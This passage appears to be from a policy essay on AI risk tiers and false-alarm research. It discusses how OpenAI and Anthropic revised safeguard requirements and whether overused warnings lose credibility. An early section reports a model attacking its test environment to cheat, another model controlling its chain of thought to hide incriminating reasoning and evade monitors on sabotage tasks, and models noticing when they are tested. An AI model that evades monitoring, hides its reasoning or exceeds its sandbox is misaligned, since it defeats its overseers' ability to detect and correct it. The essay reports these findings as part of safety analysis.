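Both frameworks allowed development to continue after a Critical rating once the safeguards were good enough. Many readers would have expected a stricter rule, and the critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* had summarized the tier as an instruction to stop training and, ideally, return to an earlier version of the model.

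OpenAI paused part of the work. By August 18, some training and testing of Astra met the new security requirements and could go ahead, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting. OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28, four days before it confirmed the rating. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The Hugging Face break-in was a second reason for these pauses.

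OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes substantial safeguards. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and required a version to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Only a limited group could use new versions at first. Automated monitors could alert people with the power to stop the model's work.

Before the release, OpenAI tested whether Astra would refuse to help hackers who tried to trick it. Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the separate classifiers that also screen requests. OpenAI first gave access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, which is the closest AI equivalent to a secrecy compartment.

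OpenAI also ran tests, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never tried. The company later added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, partly because models can sometimes tell they are being tested.

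Meanwhile, one of the main safeguards had become weaker: monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. OpenAI found that Astra could control this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security rules in the first place, so the overall risk may still have fallen. But the case shows how a requirement can become less effective as models improve, even if the company applies it more widely.

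The 2023 framework would have allowed the release only if OpenAI showed that Astra, with its safeguards, was no more than a Medium risk. Medium roughly described a tool that might double the productivity of skilled attackers. Astra may have met this condition, especially since the framework accepted restricting access to trusted users as a safeguard. We can't check, because OpenAI didn't publish a rating of Astra with its safeguards.

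The new safeguards also depend less on the tiers. The monitoring during training, for example, applies above a certain level of capability, whether a model is rated High or Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that the company have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify such practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, organizes the safeguards by stage: research, internal use and release. If this approach replaces the old one, a model's tier will indicate less about how the model is handled, but safety won't suffer, because even models in lower tiers will get strong protection.

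### Anthropic's revisions

The clearest example of dilution is a change Anthropic made on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with the first ASL-3 safeguards. ASL-3 included a security standard against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The earlier wording also covered theft by employees with some access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", including people who already had such access or could request it.

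Anthropic regarded the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disagreed, because many employees might have that kind of access. He also objected that the company had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. ASL-3 therefore required less protection on the day Anthropic first used it than it had two weeks earlier. This doesn't show that ASL-3 security was poor, since the standard still covered most outside thieves, and stopping a determined insider is among the hardest problems in security.

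ASL-4 had the same gap as OpenAI's Critical tier. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. When Opus 4 came out, the policy still described ASL-4 mainly through aims such as protecting model weights against states, and left the detailed standard for later.

In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned that plan in version 3.0 of the policy. The new version separates what the company intends to do regardless of its rivals, including publishing risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list includes strong protections that Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt alone. Anthropic also removed its commitment to pause development if safeguards weren't ready.

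This loosened the requirements much more for future models than for those already on sale. Anthropic kept the safeguards on existing models, including those at ASL-3, but no longer assured people that it would stop if it ever built a model it couldn't protect against a foreign intelligence service.

Later revisions have been smaller. The July 2026 version kept the two lists. When Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, it changed which models belong in the tier but kept the tier's requirements.

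### Lowered promises or more honest ones?

Critics see a pattern in these changes. A company earns trust by promising strict safeguards for a distant tier, then concludes that the promise was unrealistic when a model gets close. Such promises are easy to make because the company doesn't have to act on them until a model reaches the tier. If it can revise them at that point, they never constrain it when it matters.

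Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had earlier promoted if-then commitments for AI, defend the new policy by arguing that unworkable commitments are worse than frank ones. A company that has promised to do something impossible if a model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. It could also define ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet. Either choice would make the policy less honest while leaving it looking strict. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it would do only with others, and so at least told governments not to count on it to do the latter by itself.

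This defense is persuasive for protection against states, which no company may be able to achieve quickly without government help. A promise to stop without such protection might have removed Anthropic from the frontier while less careful rivals continued. The defense is weaker as a reason to drop the pause commitment entirely, because Anthropic could have kept a narrower one. For example, it could have promised to pause for a fixed number of months while it sought help, or to let an outside body decide whether a safeguard was really impossible.

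The timing fits both accounts. A company that wanted to escape its promises would revise them shortly before they fell due, but so would an honest company that learned what a safeguard involved only when it tried to build it. Whether the changes strengthen or weaken the requirements is better evidence. An honest company should sometimes learn that a requirement was too weak, as OpenAI did when it added monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. If everything a company learned led it to weaken its requirements, the critics' account would become more likely.

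### If a rival does less

Some frameworks let a company relax its requirements in response to a competitor's actions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced OpenAI's version, which lets the company lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that its adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

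The reasoning is about marginal risk, the harm that one more model adds. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's filters prevent little. But the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival is weak when the rival has almost no safeguards. If the rival uses none of ten standard safeguards, OpenAI could use one and still meet that condition. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition holds.

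If several companies have such clauses, one careless developer can lead the rest to weaken their safeguards. Suppose company A has no safeguards, and B, C and D each promise to do somewhat more than the least careful company. B, C and D can each correctly say that cutting their own safeguards adds little risk, since A's model is already available. Yet the cuts together might add a lot of risk, because A's model might be hard to use or the authorities might shut it down, and the other three would already have weakened their safeguards.

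OpenAI's framework can also produce the same result less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies protect comparable models. The framework doesn't attach the competitor clause's conditions to this judgment, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a decision without OpenAI publicly announcing any adjustment. OpenAI didn't invoke the competitor clause when it announced Astra's release.

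Anthropic's exception grew over time. In 2023 the company foresaw loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward disaster. Under the policy in force when Opus 4 came out, it could consider lowering its safeguards if any frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 built dependence on others into the policy itself, so the company no longer needs an exception for the measures it only recommends. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

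### Did cautious ratings cause the changes?

OpenAI rewrote the requirements for High in April 2025, before its first High rating in biology, and Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security before any model had an ASL-3 rating. Neither tier contained any false alarms yet. This timing doesn't fit the view that crowding caused dilution, because companies would then have loosened a tier after putting many models in it.

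Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the best candidate for a case where precautionary ratings led a company to change its requirements. By then several of its models had ASL-3 safeguards, and the company cited the "zone of ambiguity" in its biology tests as one reason for the revision. But its chief science officer also cited competition, and Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards. The requirements it dropped were mainly for higher tiers, where no models had been placed.

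A cautious doubt rule may still have contributed by making requirements apply sooner. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and it estimates the chances that each one is dangerous at 1%, 3%, 10%, 40% and 70%. If its policy requires the strongest safeguards whenever the chance is above 2%, it needs them by the second model, six months after the first. If the policy requires them only when danger is more likely than not, it needs them by the fifth, two years after the first. If the safeguards take 18 months to build, the company can meet the later deadline but not the earlier one, so under the cautious rule it must pause, break its policy or rewrite it.

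Anthropic was approaching that position in early 2026. Under its 2025 policy, failing to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold had the same effect as crossing it, and the threshold for automating AI research was becoming harder to rule out. The next tier's protections didn't exist. Anthropic dropped both the doubt rule and the fixed requirements, which would make sense if the two had become unworkable together. It hasn't said that this is why it dropped the doubt rule. The cost of the safeguards and the pressure of competition would have caused the same problem under a less cautious rule, only later.

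OpenAI, by contrast, made its requirements stricter in August 2026 after a precautionary Critical rating, adding isolation, monitoring and alignment tests. This is the most direct test so far of what happens when a developer rates a model too dangerous to handle normally, although the break-in was also a cause.

### A fixed line in a growing field

A tier can also gain models because its threshold stays fixed while the field advances. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

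When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, very few models were above the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released that March, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast with 90% confidence that the count would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. They also forecast that each year would add more models than the last.

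This can happen without any official becoming more cautious. The rule stays the same while more ordinary cases cross it, as with the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions. Whether the added models are false alarms depends on what the tier is meant to identify. If it is meant to identify models at least as dangerous as GPT-4 was, most of them may belong there. But the Act defines the relevant abilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. By that standard, a model that would have led the field in 2023 but is mediocre in 2028 does not qualify, even though it uses enough computing to trigger the presumption.

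Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the computing used in the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. A moving threshold keeps the tier small enough for regulators to examine each model closely. But it also releases models from scrutiny once others overtake them, even if they are no safer than before.

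The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Raising it would not dilute the tier's requirements, because the models still above it would face the same duties. But raising it would help only temporarily. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models will have passed even 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

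## Whether people stop heeding labels that are used too often

Even if a company keeps a tier's requirements intact, readers may stop taking the label seriously. In the earlier invented example, a security team ignored the High label once only 6% of High models were dangerous. Researchers have studied how people respond to classified documents, tornado warnings, hospital monitors and terrorism alerts, and the findings differ on how much false alarms matter.

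### Justice Stewart's claim

The best-known version of the idea comes from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In a concurring opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), Justice Potter Stewart wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". He said that cynical or careless people would disregard such a system, and people intent on protecting or promoting themselves would manipulate it. Stewart accepted that national defense often needs absolute secrecy, and he was advising presidents to avoid secrecy for its own sake rather than reporting a finding.

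For Stewart to be right about disregard, readers must notice that many labels are needless. They must then trust the label less in general, not only on papers they recognize as harmless, and handle real secrets less carefully as a result.

Readers do notice some needless labels. Goitein's 2023 Senate testimony includes a diplomat's cable about a wedding in Dagestan, whose paragraph on local wedding customs was marked Confidential. A student's paper on espionage in the Air Force had a page marked Secret that contained only a quotation from a spy novel. In The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, a former intelligence officer recalls that the American names for Baghdad's roads were technically classified, although every journalist there knew them and maps showing them hung in Iraqi police stations. Other needless labels are much harder to spot. For example, few readers could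 say whether the range of a ten-year-old radar still needs protection.

The evidence that needless labels reduce trust is testimony from people who knew the classification system well but did not measure the effect. In 1956, the Coolidge committee found a "casual attitude toward classified information" in the Defense Department. It compared overclassification to Prohibition, arguing that Americans don't follow rules they consider unnecessary or unreasonable. William Leonard, then the director of ISOO, told a House subcommittee in 2005 that information is protected by people, not by safes or alarms, and that it is hard to make people comply once they lose faith in the process. *Could Secrecy Caps Reduce Over-Classification?* (Schwellenbach, 2013) accurately describes the loss of respect as "a common belief".

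The evidence that people handle real secrets carelessly is mainly anecdotal. The officer in The Bulwark writes that strict rules govern carrying classified papers, but everyone in the field kept them in a trouser pocket. Many of those papers may have been trivial. The military marked the details of the officer's firefights Secret, even though reporters were often in the vehicles. Soldiers who pocket a report like that might still take great care with the name of a spy. Barack Obama made a similar distinction when he said, "There's classified, and then there's classified." If readers can tell trivial secrets from important ones, overclassification need not endanger the important ones.

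Some of the officer's own evidence counts against Stewart's conclusion. The officer's airmen worried so much about losing their clearances that they kept their troubles from their families. The officer blames overclassification for several recent leaks, but the leakers' motives don't suggest contempt for the label. One wanted to impress his friends online and another allegedly took $42,000 for what he knew, both of which depended on other people valuing secrets.

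Overclassification could also cause lapses even if everyone still trusts the label. In The Nation's *The Original Sin Is We Classify Too Much*, Goitein explains that officials must mark every classified paragraph of an email separately and move to a secure room for any conversation that touches on a secret. Busy people will make mistakes under such rules, even if every secret deserved protection. Needless secrets also add to the number of people with clearances, which is above four million, and Goitein points out that a larger group is more likely to include someone irresponsible.

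Researchers could try to separate these explanations by studying "spillage", meaning classified information that turns up on a system or in a place not approved for it. Agencies have standard procedures for handling it. Researchers could compare how often well-justified secrets spill in offices that overclassify a lot and in offices that overclassify little, after allowing for workload, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

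### Tornado warnings

Weather researchers have come much closer to measuring the effect. The US National Weather Service issues a warning when it thinks a tornado is present or about to form, and about three in four of these warnings are false alarms. People who receive a warning decide for themselves whether to take shelter.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the strongest evidence of harm. It covers US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compares areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. These estimates account for the tornado's strength, how common tornadoes were in the area and how much notice people had.

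Many forecasters found this convincing after the deadly tornadoes of 2011. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, had been false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The forecaster James Spann told the newspaper he had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people that year. The National Weather Service came to a similar conclusion about the tornado that struck Joplin, Missouri. But these judgments were made after a disaster, when people look for a cause.

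Simmons and Sutter didn't observe how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may have more deaths for some other reason, such as terrain that makes tornadoes hard to forecast and to see coming. A better test would be to ask people whether they took shelter.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) examined how people responded to tornado warnings, using data collected within a month of particular storms. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act. The paper's coefficients imply that when a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident did anything in response to a warning were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

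Yet most of these people thought false alarms were rare. Asked to rate how frequent they were locally on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict people's ratings once the researchers allowed for other factors, and the ratings did not predict whether people acted. People may learn from experience without keeping count, or the counties may have differed in some way the researchers did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

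Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no relationship between the share of a county's tornado warnings that were false and whether people there had acted on a warning. They surveyed more than 4,000 adults in twelve southeastern states in 2016 and matched the answers to each county's warning record over the previous five years. On average, people guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, when the true figure was about 87%. Their guesses were also unrelated to their own county's record.

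The survey was probably large enough to detect the effect that the earlier study implies, which is an 18% drop in the odds of acting for a ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio. Based on the survey's published odds ratios and p-values, the drop could have been about 6% at most, so the two results appear to conflict.

Differences in method may explain some of this. Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent storm, whereas Lim and colleagues relied on memories that could be much older. The false alarm rates that Lim and colleagues compared also varied little. Most were high, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false.

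Lim and colleagues also asked how people react to a false alarm. About 58% said it made them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. People reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, but no more anger. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted than those who thought they were rare. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more care.

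People who do distrust warnings seem less likely to heed them. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), a large regional survey, found that people who considered the warning system inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People who trusted it less were also less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical storm, though they might act differently in a real one. But inaccuracy in this study included tornadoes that came without a warning, so an agency that warns less often to avoid false alarms may lose trust through its misses instead. Simmons and Sutter reached a similar conclusion from casualty figures. Longer notice saved about as many lives as false alarms took, so the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in exchange for longer notice, or the reverse.

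On this evidence, false alarms probably weaken the response to tornado warnings somewhat, but people don't stop responding, even though most warnings are false. Even the largest estimate, 29% more deaths, is far smaller than the increase we would expect if people ignored warnings altogether.

### Hospital alarms

Intensive care nurses hear many false alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but there were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A patient brushing their teeth can falsely trigger an alarm for an abnormal heart rhythm. Specialists checked 12,671 of these heart rhythm alarms and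 found that 88.8% were false.

Many true alarms also required no response. The specialists confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, but 93% of these episodes ended too soon to need treatment. Published rates vary partly because some researchers count wrong alarms and others count alarms that require no action. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites false-alarm rates between 86% and 99.5%. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* (2025) reports that fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms require staff to act.

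Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* and found that they took more than ten minutes on average to respond. Fewer than 1% of the alarms required action, so the delay was nearly always harmless. Responding slowly may be a sensible way to divide limited time among patients, but a nurse who does so for every alarm will eventually be late to one that requires action.

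Bonafide's earlier study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), found that nurses took longer to respond when they had recently heard more needless alarms. People in laboratory experiments also quickly learn to ignore alarms that are often false, or to answer them more slowly. However, hectic shifts could also explain the hospital result, since they can produce more alarms and leave nurses less time to answer them.

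*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how well nurses responded to alarms. It counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it, and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they were trained with a manual and 46.9% afterwards. They silenced, ignored or delayed answering the rest. Ali and Alharbi (2024), in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, surveyed 216 nurses in Saudi Arabia and found more alarm fatigue among those who had lost trust in alarms because so many were false. Both trust and fatigue were self-reported, so a generally frustrated nurse might report low trust and high fatigue.

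In 2010, a patient at a well-known American hospital died in the way Stewart's argument predicts. The patient's heart stopped after several alarms for a low heart rate, which nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, and regulators have since linked alarm fatigue to other deaths.

However, alarm fatigue combines distrust with overload. A noise every eight minutes would wear people out even if every alarm were true. A company rates only a few models a year, so the ratings themselves won't overload anyone.

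### The color-coded terrorism alert

The Homeland Security Advisory System, which the United States introduced in March 2002, is the public warning that most resembles an AI risk tier. Its five levels of terrorism risk were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The national level never fell below yellow, and the public mostly saw only yellow and orange. Officials raised it to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, and after that they used the higher levels only for particular places or industries. They used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after the police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. The rest of aviation went to orange and stayed there until the system ended in 2011.

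In 2009, the Department of Homeland Security asked a task force to review the system. Its leaders were William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, and Frances Townsend, a former homeland security adviser to George W. Bush. The task force concluded that the public was at best indifferent to the alerts and at worst had lost confidence in them.

The alerts still affected people whose job was to respond to them. The economists Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2005 that crime in Washington, D.C., fell by about 7% on days when the alert was orange. They attributed this to the extra police the city put on the streets. Those officers were deployed whether or not they or the public took the alert seriously.

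The system's failure with the public is weak evidence that false alarms make people stop heeding warnings. When officials raised the alert and no attack followed, the warning may have been false or the extra security may have deterred the attackers, and people usually could not tell which. They also had other reasons to discount the alerts, which were vague about the threat, gave little practical advice and led some critics to suspect political motives.

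The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the color-coded alerts in April 2011. It has two kinds of alert: "elevated", for a credible threat, and "imminent", for one that is also specific and close at hand. Each alert expires on a set date unless officials extend it, and there is no permanent background level.

For more than four years, officials issued no alerts. In December 2015, they added a milder notice, the bulletin, for general trends that didn't justify an alert. Bulletins expire too, but officials can issue new ones, and one was in force almost continuously from January 2021 to November 2023. Alerts remained rare, but the bulletins had brought back a nearly permanent warning.

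### What makes a false alarm harmful

These cases suggest that false alarms do the most harm when people can see the mistake, when responding is a burden, when nobody explains the mistake afterwards, and when people are free to ignore the next warning. No study tested all four conditions together, and the evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others.

Almost by definition, people can stop heeding a warning only if they are free to ignore it. A nurse can silence a monitor and a family can stay where it is, but the police in Washington had to follow orders.

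People should learn to distrust a warning faster when they can see its mistakes. A nurse who answers an alarm and finds the patient brushing their teeth knows at once that it was false. Most people in the tornado surveys badly underestimated how many warnings were false, which may be why false alarms had little or no effect there. But people lost confidence in the terrorism alerts without being able to tell which ones were mistaken, so a warning can lose credibility even if nobody proves it wrong.

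Explaining false alarms is a promising remedy, but these studies did not test it. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody officially tells the public when a tornado warning turns out to be false, or why. About 35% of their respondents described a false alarm as a warning given without good reason, and a few spoke of lies. Others saw a false alarm as a reasonable forecast that didn't come true. An explanation might move people from the first view to the second, but the researchers didn't find a consistent link between these views and how many false alarms people thought they had experienced.

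The claim that people are more likely to ignore warnings that are burdensome to follow is mostly an inference. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, and people feel relieved when nothing happens. Officials who handle secrets, like nurses, have to deal with warnings throughout the working day, and most of the complaints come from these two groups.

### Who has to believe an AI rating?

The table applies these conditions to the people who might respond to a High rating.

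| Audience | What the rating asks of them | Can they recognize a false alarm? | Can they ignore the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | apply the required safeguards | sometimes, from later tests | no, unless managers change the policy |
| Customers | put up with refusals and delays | often, when a harmless request fails | not while using that model |
| Regulators | consider inspections or new rules | rarely | yes |
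| Rival developers | test and protect similar models | partly, by testing their own models | yes, unless a law or their own policy prevents it |
| The public | pay attention, and perhaps support regulation | almost never | yes |

Inside the company, the label can work even if nobody believes it. An engineer who thought Claude Opus 4 was harmless still had to run the ASL-3 classifiers, just as the police in Washington had to patrol when the terror alert level was orange. Disbelief matters more among executives, who can rewrite what the tier requires.

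Alarm fatigue also matters among the staff who handle the alerts that a rating triggers. OpenAI's monitors, for example, can alert people who have the power to stop Astra's work. If nearly all of those alerts turn out to be harmless, the people reading them will, much like the nurses, see frequent mistakes and be free to respond slowly. A monitoring team could therefore develop alarm fatigue even if the company had rated only one model High and the rating was correct.

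Customers experience the false alarms most directly. When a filter sends a biologist's ordinary laboratory question to a weaker model, the biologist can tell that the question was harmless and loses time. The biologist may come to resent the filter, switch to a competitor's model or look for ways around the safeguards. This wouldn't necessarily change the biologist's opinion of the risk rating, since a dangerous model can have a filter that flags harmless questions.

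If a company rates a model High, adds safeguards and nothing terrible happens, regulators and the public can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous. People who saw terrorism alerts had the same problem. Developers do explain their ratings better than the government explained its alert colors, because they usually publish test results with them. But they have said less afterwards about whether the ratings were right. For example, people who heard Anthropic's warning about Opus 4 in May 2025 never learned whether it was warranted.

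Rival developers are better placed to check a rating, because they can run similar tests on models of similar ability. But they also have a commercial reason to decide that the danger is exaggerated, because if they agreed with the rating, they would have to pay for their own safeguards.

People who cry wolf lose an audience that used to believe them, whereas Anthropic, while it was itself uncertain, had trouble persuading governments in the first place. Using the label more carefully would help prevent that loss of trust, but only better evidence of danger would help with persuading governments initially.

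### Are people already discounting AI ratings?

There is very little direct evidence. No published survey seems to have followed the same people through a series of ratings to see whether their concern faded. No one seems to have run the obvious experiment either, which is to tell some people that a model is the first to be rated High, tell others that it is the tenth, and ask both groups what should be done about it.

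The best-known accusation of crying wolf in AI predates the tiers. In February 2019, OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because it feared misuse. Critics accused the company of hype. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. Everyone could see how the warning turned out, but nobody measured whether the episode made people less willing to believe the company later.

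More recent accusations have mostly been about motives. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would suit it. He was responding to an essay by one of the company's founders, not to a rating. His accusation could lower trust in the ratings, as could the charge that high ratings are marketing, but neither claims that earlier ratings proved false. That claim would be hard to support now, because no developer has withdrawn a precautionary rating and no outsider has shown one to be wrong.

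Axios showed no obvious fatigue with the label when it covered Astra's Critical rating, though one article is a very small sample. It reported OpenAI's announcement as important news. Its main reservation was about the burden the restrictions place on defenders, and it didn't suggest that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. But Astra was the first model to receive this rating, so the article can't show how journalists will respond to later Critical ratings.

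The effect on governments is just as hard to see. OpenAI had told the White House about the August delay, but that doesn't show that officials were persuaded. Governments also had other reasons to worry about AI and hacking that summer, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Unless officials say the rating influenced them, nobody can separate its effect from that of those other concerns.

Astra may even have made OpenAI's warnings more credible, because outsiders can confirm the two security flaws it discovered, whereas nobody could confirm the possible danger from Opus 4. The tornado surveys give some reason to think people are more likely to act on warnings they find credible. Among Lim and colleagues' respondents, the odds of having acted on a warning were 15% to 18% higher for every ten points higher they rated the accuracy of tornado alerts.

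## Rules that keep a cautious tier meaningful

Critics of government secrecy have proposed many ways to stop officials from overusing high classification labels, and AI researchers have begun to propose similar rules for risk tiers. Agencies have tried few of these remedies, so most are supported more by reasoning than by results. Emergency medicine has a better record with a cautious rule, because hospitals can count how often the rule leads to too much caution and how often to too little.

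### Deadlines for doubtful ratings

A company has little reason to revisit a precautionary rating once its safeguards are running. A deadline would require it to decide whether the model belongs in the tier. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order gave officials 30 days to resolve doubts about whether to classify information, and terrorism alerts now expire unless officials extend them.

In 2011, Goitein and Shapiro proposed a stricter limit for some secrets. An official planning a military operation for the next day could classify a document without explaining why, but would then have ten days to supply the reasons, with automatic email reminders. If the official gave none, the document would stop being classified.

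Letting a High rating expire at a missed deadline would be reckless for an AI model, because a company could then drop expensive safeguards by missing the deadline. It would be safer to keep the rating in force and make the company publish what it had learned, why it could not decide and when it would. Presidents repeatedly extended Bill Clinton's deadline for releasing old records, so an outside reviewer should probably have to approve each extension.

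The right deadline for confirming a cautious rating depends on how quickly tests can settle the question. OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra's hacking ability in 25 days, but the results of the large laboratory trial with novices came out almost nine months after Claude Opus 4's release. A company with only 30 days to decide on a biology rating would have much the same evidence on the last day as on the first. It would probably confirm the rating to be safe, and readers would think it had established the risk when it was still unsure.

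### Separate marks for precautionary and confirmed ratings

A company can tell readers more without being less cautious by marking precautionary and confirmed ratings differently. In the earlier example, 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and the company gives a High rating to every model that scores above about 0.1. That puts 48 models in the High tier, and about one in ten of them is dangerous. Suppose the company calls a High rating confirmed if the model scores above 2 and precautionary if it scores lower.

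| Mark | Models | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| High, confirmed | 4 | 42% |
| High, precautionary | 45 | 7% |
| Low | 52 | 0.8% |

The labels now remove 0.055 bits of uncertainty instead of 0.033, which is more than any single cut-off removes in that example. The errors do no more harm than before, because every High model still gets the same safeguards.

The same safeguards must apply to both marks. About three of the five dangerous models in the example have only a precautionary rating, so a company that protected those models less would leave most of the dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Readers could make the same mistake by taking "precautionary" to mean "harmless". Publishing a rough probability with the mark would help, although companies can't estimate them well.

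Developers already make this distinction in prose, though not consistently. Anthropic's phrase "treated as", for example, is ambiguous. Secrecy labels don't show the distinction. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general found that the agency had classified some of the data in a scientific report even though the report expressed doubts about whether releasing the data would threaten national security. The agency's security office later gave the inspector general a satisfactory explanation, but a reader who saw only the label would not have known about the doubts.

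### Written reasons, audits and penalties

Goitein and Shapiro's plan tries to change officials' incentives. Officials would have to write down the damage that disclosure would do, on a short electronic form, and being able to describe it if asked would no longer be enough. Someone who classifies memos out of habit might leave one unclassified if they had to give a reason.

The answers would stay attached to the document. If an agency removed a paragraph from its classification guide, software could find every document that relied on that paragraph. An AI company could similarly record which earlier test results each High rating depends on. If a trial later cleared an earlier model, the company would know which other ratings to reconsider.

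Inspectors general would audit randomly chosen officials, reading perhaps 20 to 30 documents from each. Officials would face a second audit six months later if more than 25% of their decisions were wrong or unsupported, if they had ignored procedures, or if they had classified even one document for a forbidden purpose such as hiding misconduct. Continued failure would lead to retraining, then a bad personnel report, then suspension and finally loss of the authority to classify. Managers whose staff kept overclassifying could lose bonuses.

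The 25% limit leaves room for honest disagreement. With 25 documents, an official who gets 10% of decisions wrong has about a 1% chance of exceeding it, while one who gets half wrong has a 99% chance. An AI company rates too few models for such a test to work as well. But an auditor could take a random sample of the requests that a model's safeguards block and ask experts how many were harmless. That would measure the burden of the safeguards, but not whether the model needed them.

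Two other parts of the plan encourage restraint more directly. Officials who mark documents by applying earlier decisions would face no punishment for leaving information unmarked when its status was ambiguous. People with clearances could challenge markings anonymously and receive a small cash award if they won.

Protecting people who leave things unmarked would be dangerous in AI, because it would let an ambiguous model go without safeguards. A safer rule would protect employees who argue for a lower rating while the safeguards stay on. Rewards could be easier to adapt to AI if a company paid outside researchers for strong evidence that a rating was either too high or too low, much as Anthropic already pays people who defeat its safeguards.

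Goitein and Shapiro wanted one or two agencies to test the plan for two or three years, but none seems to have done so. In September 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* still proposed awards for successful challenges and financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify.

### What the inspectors general found

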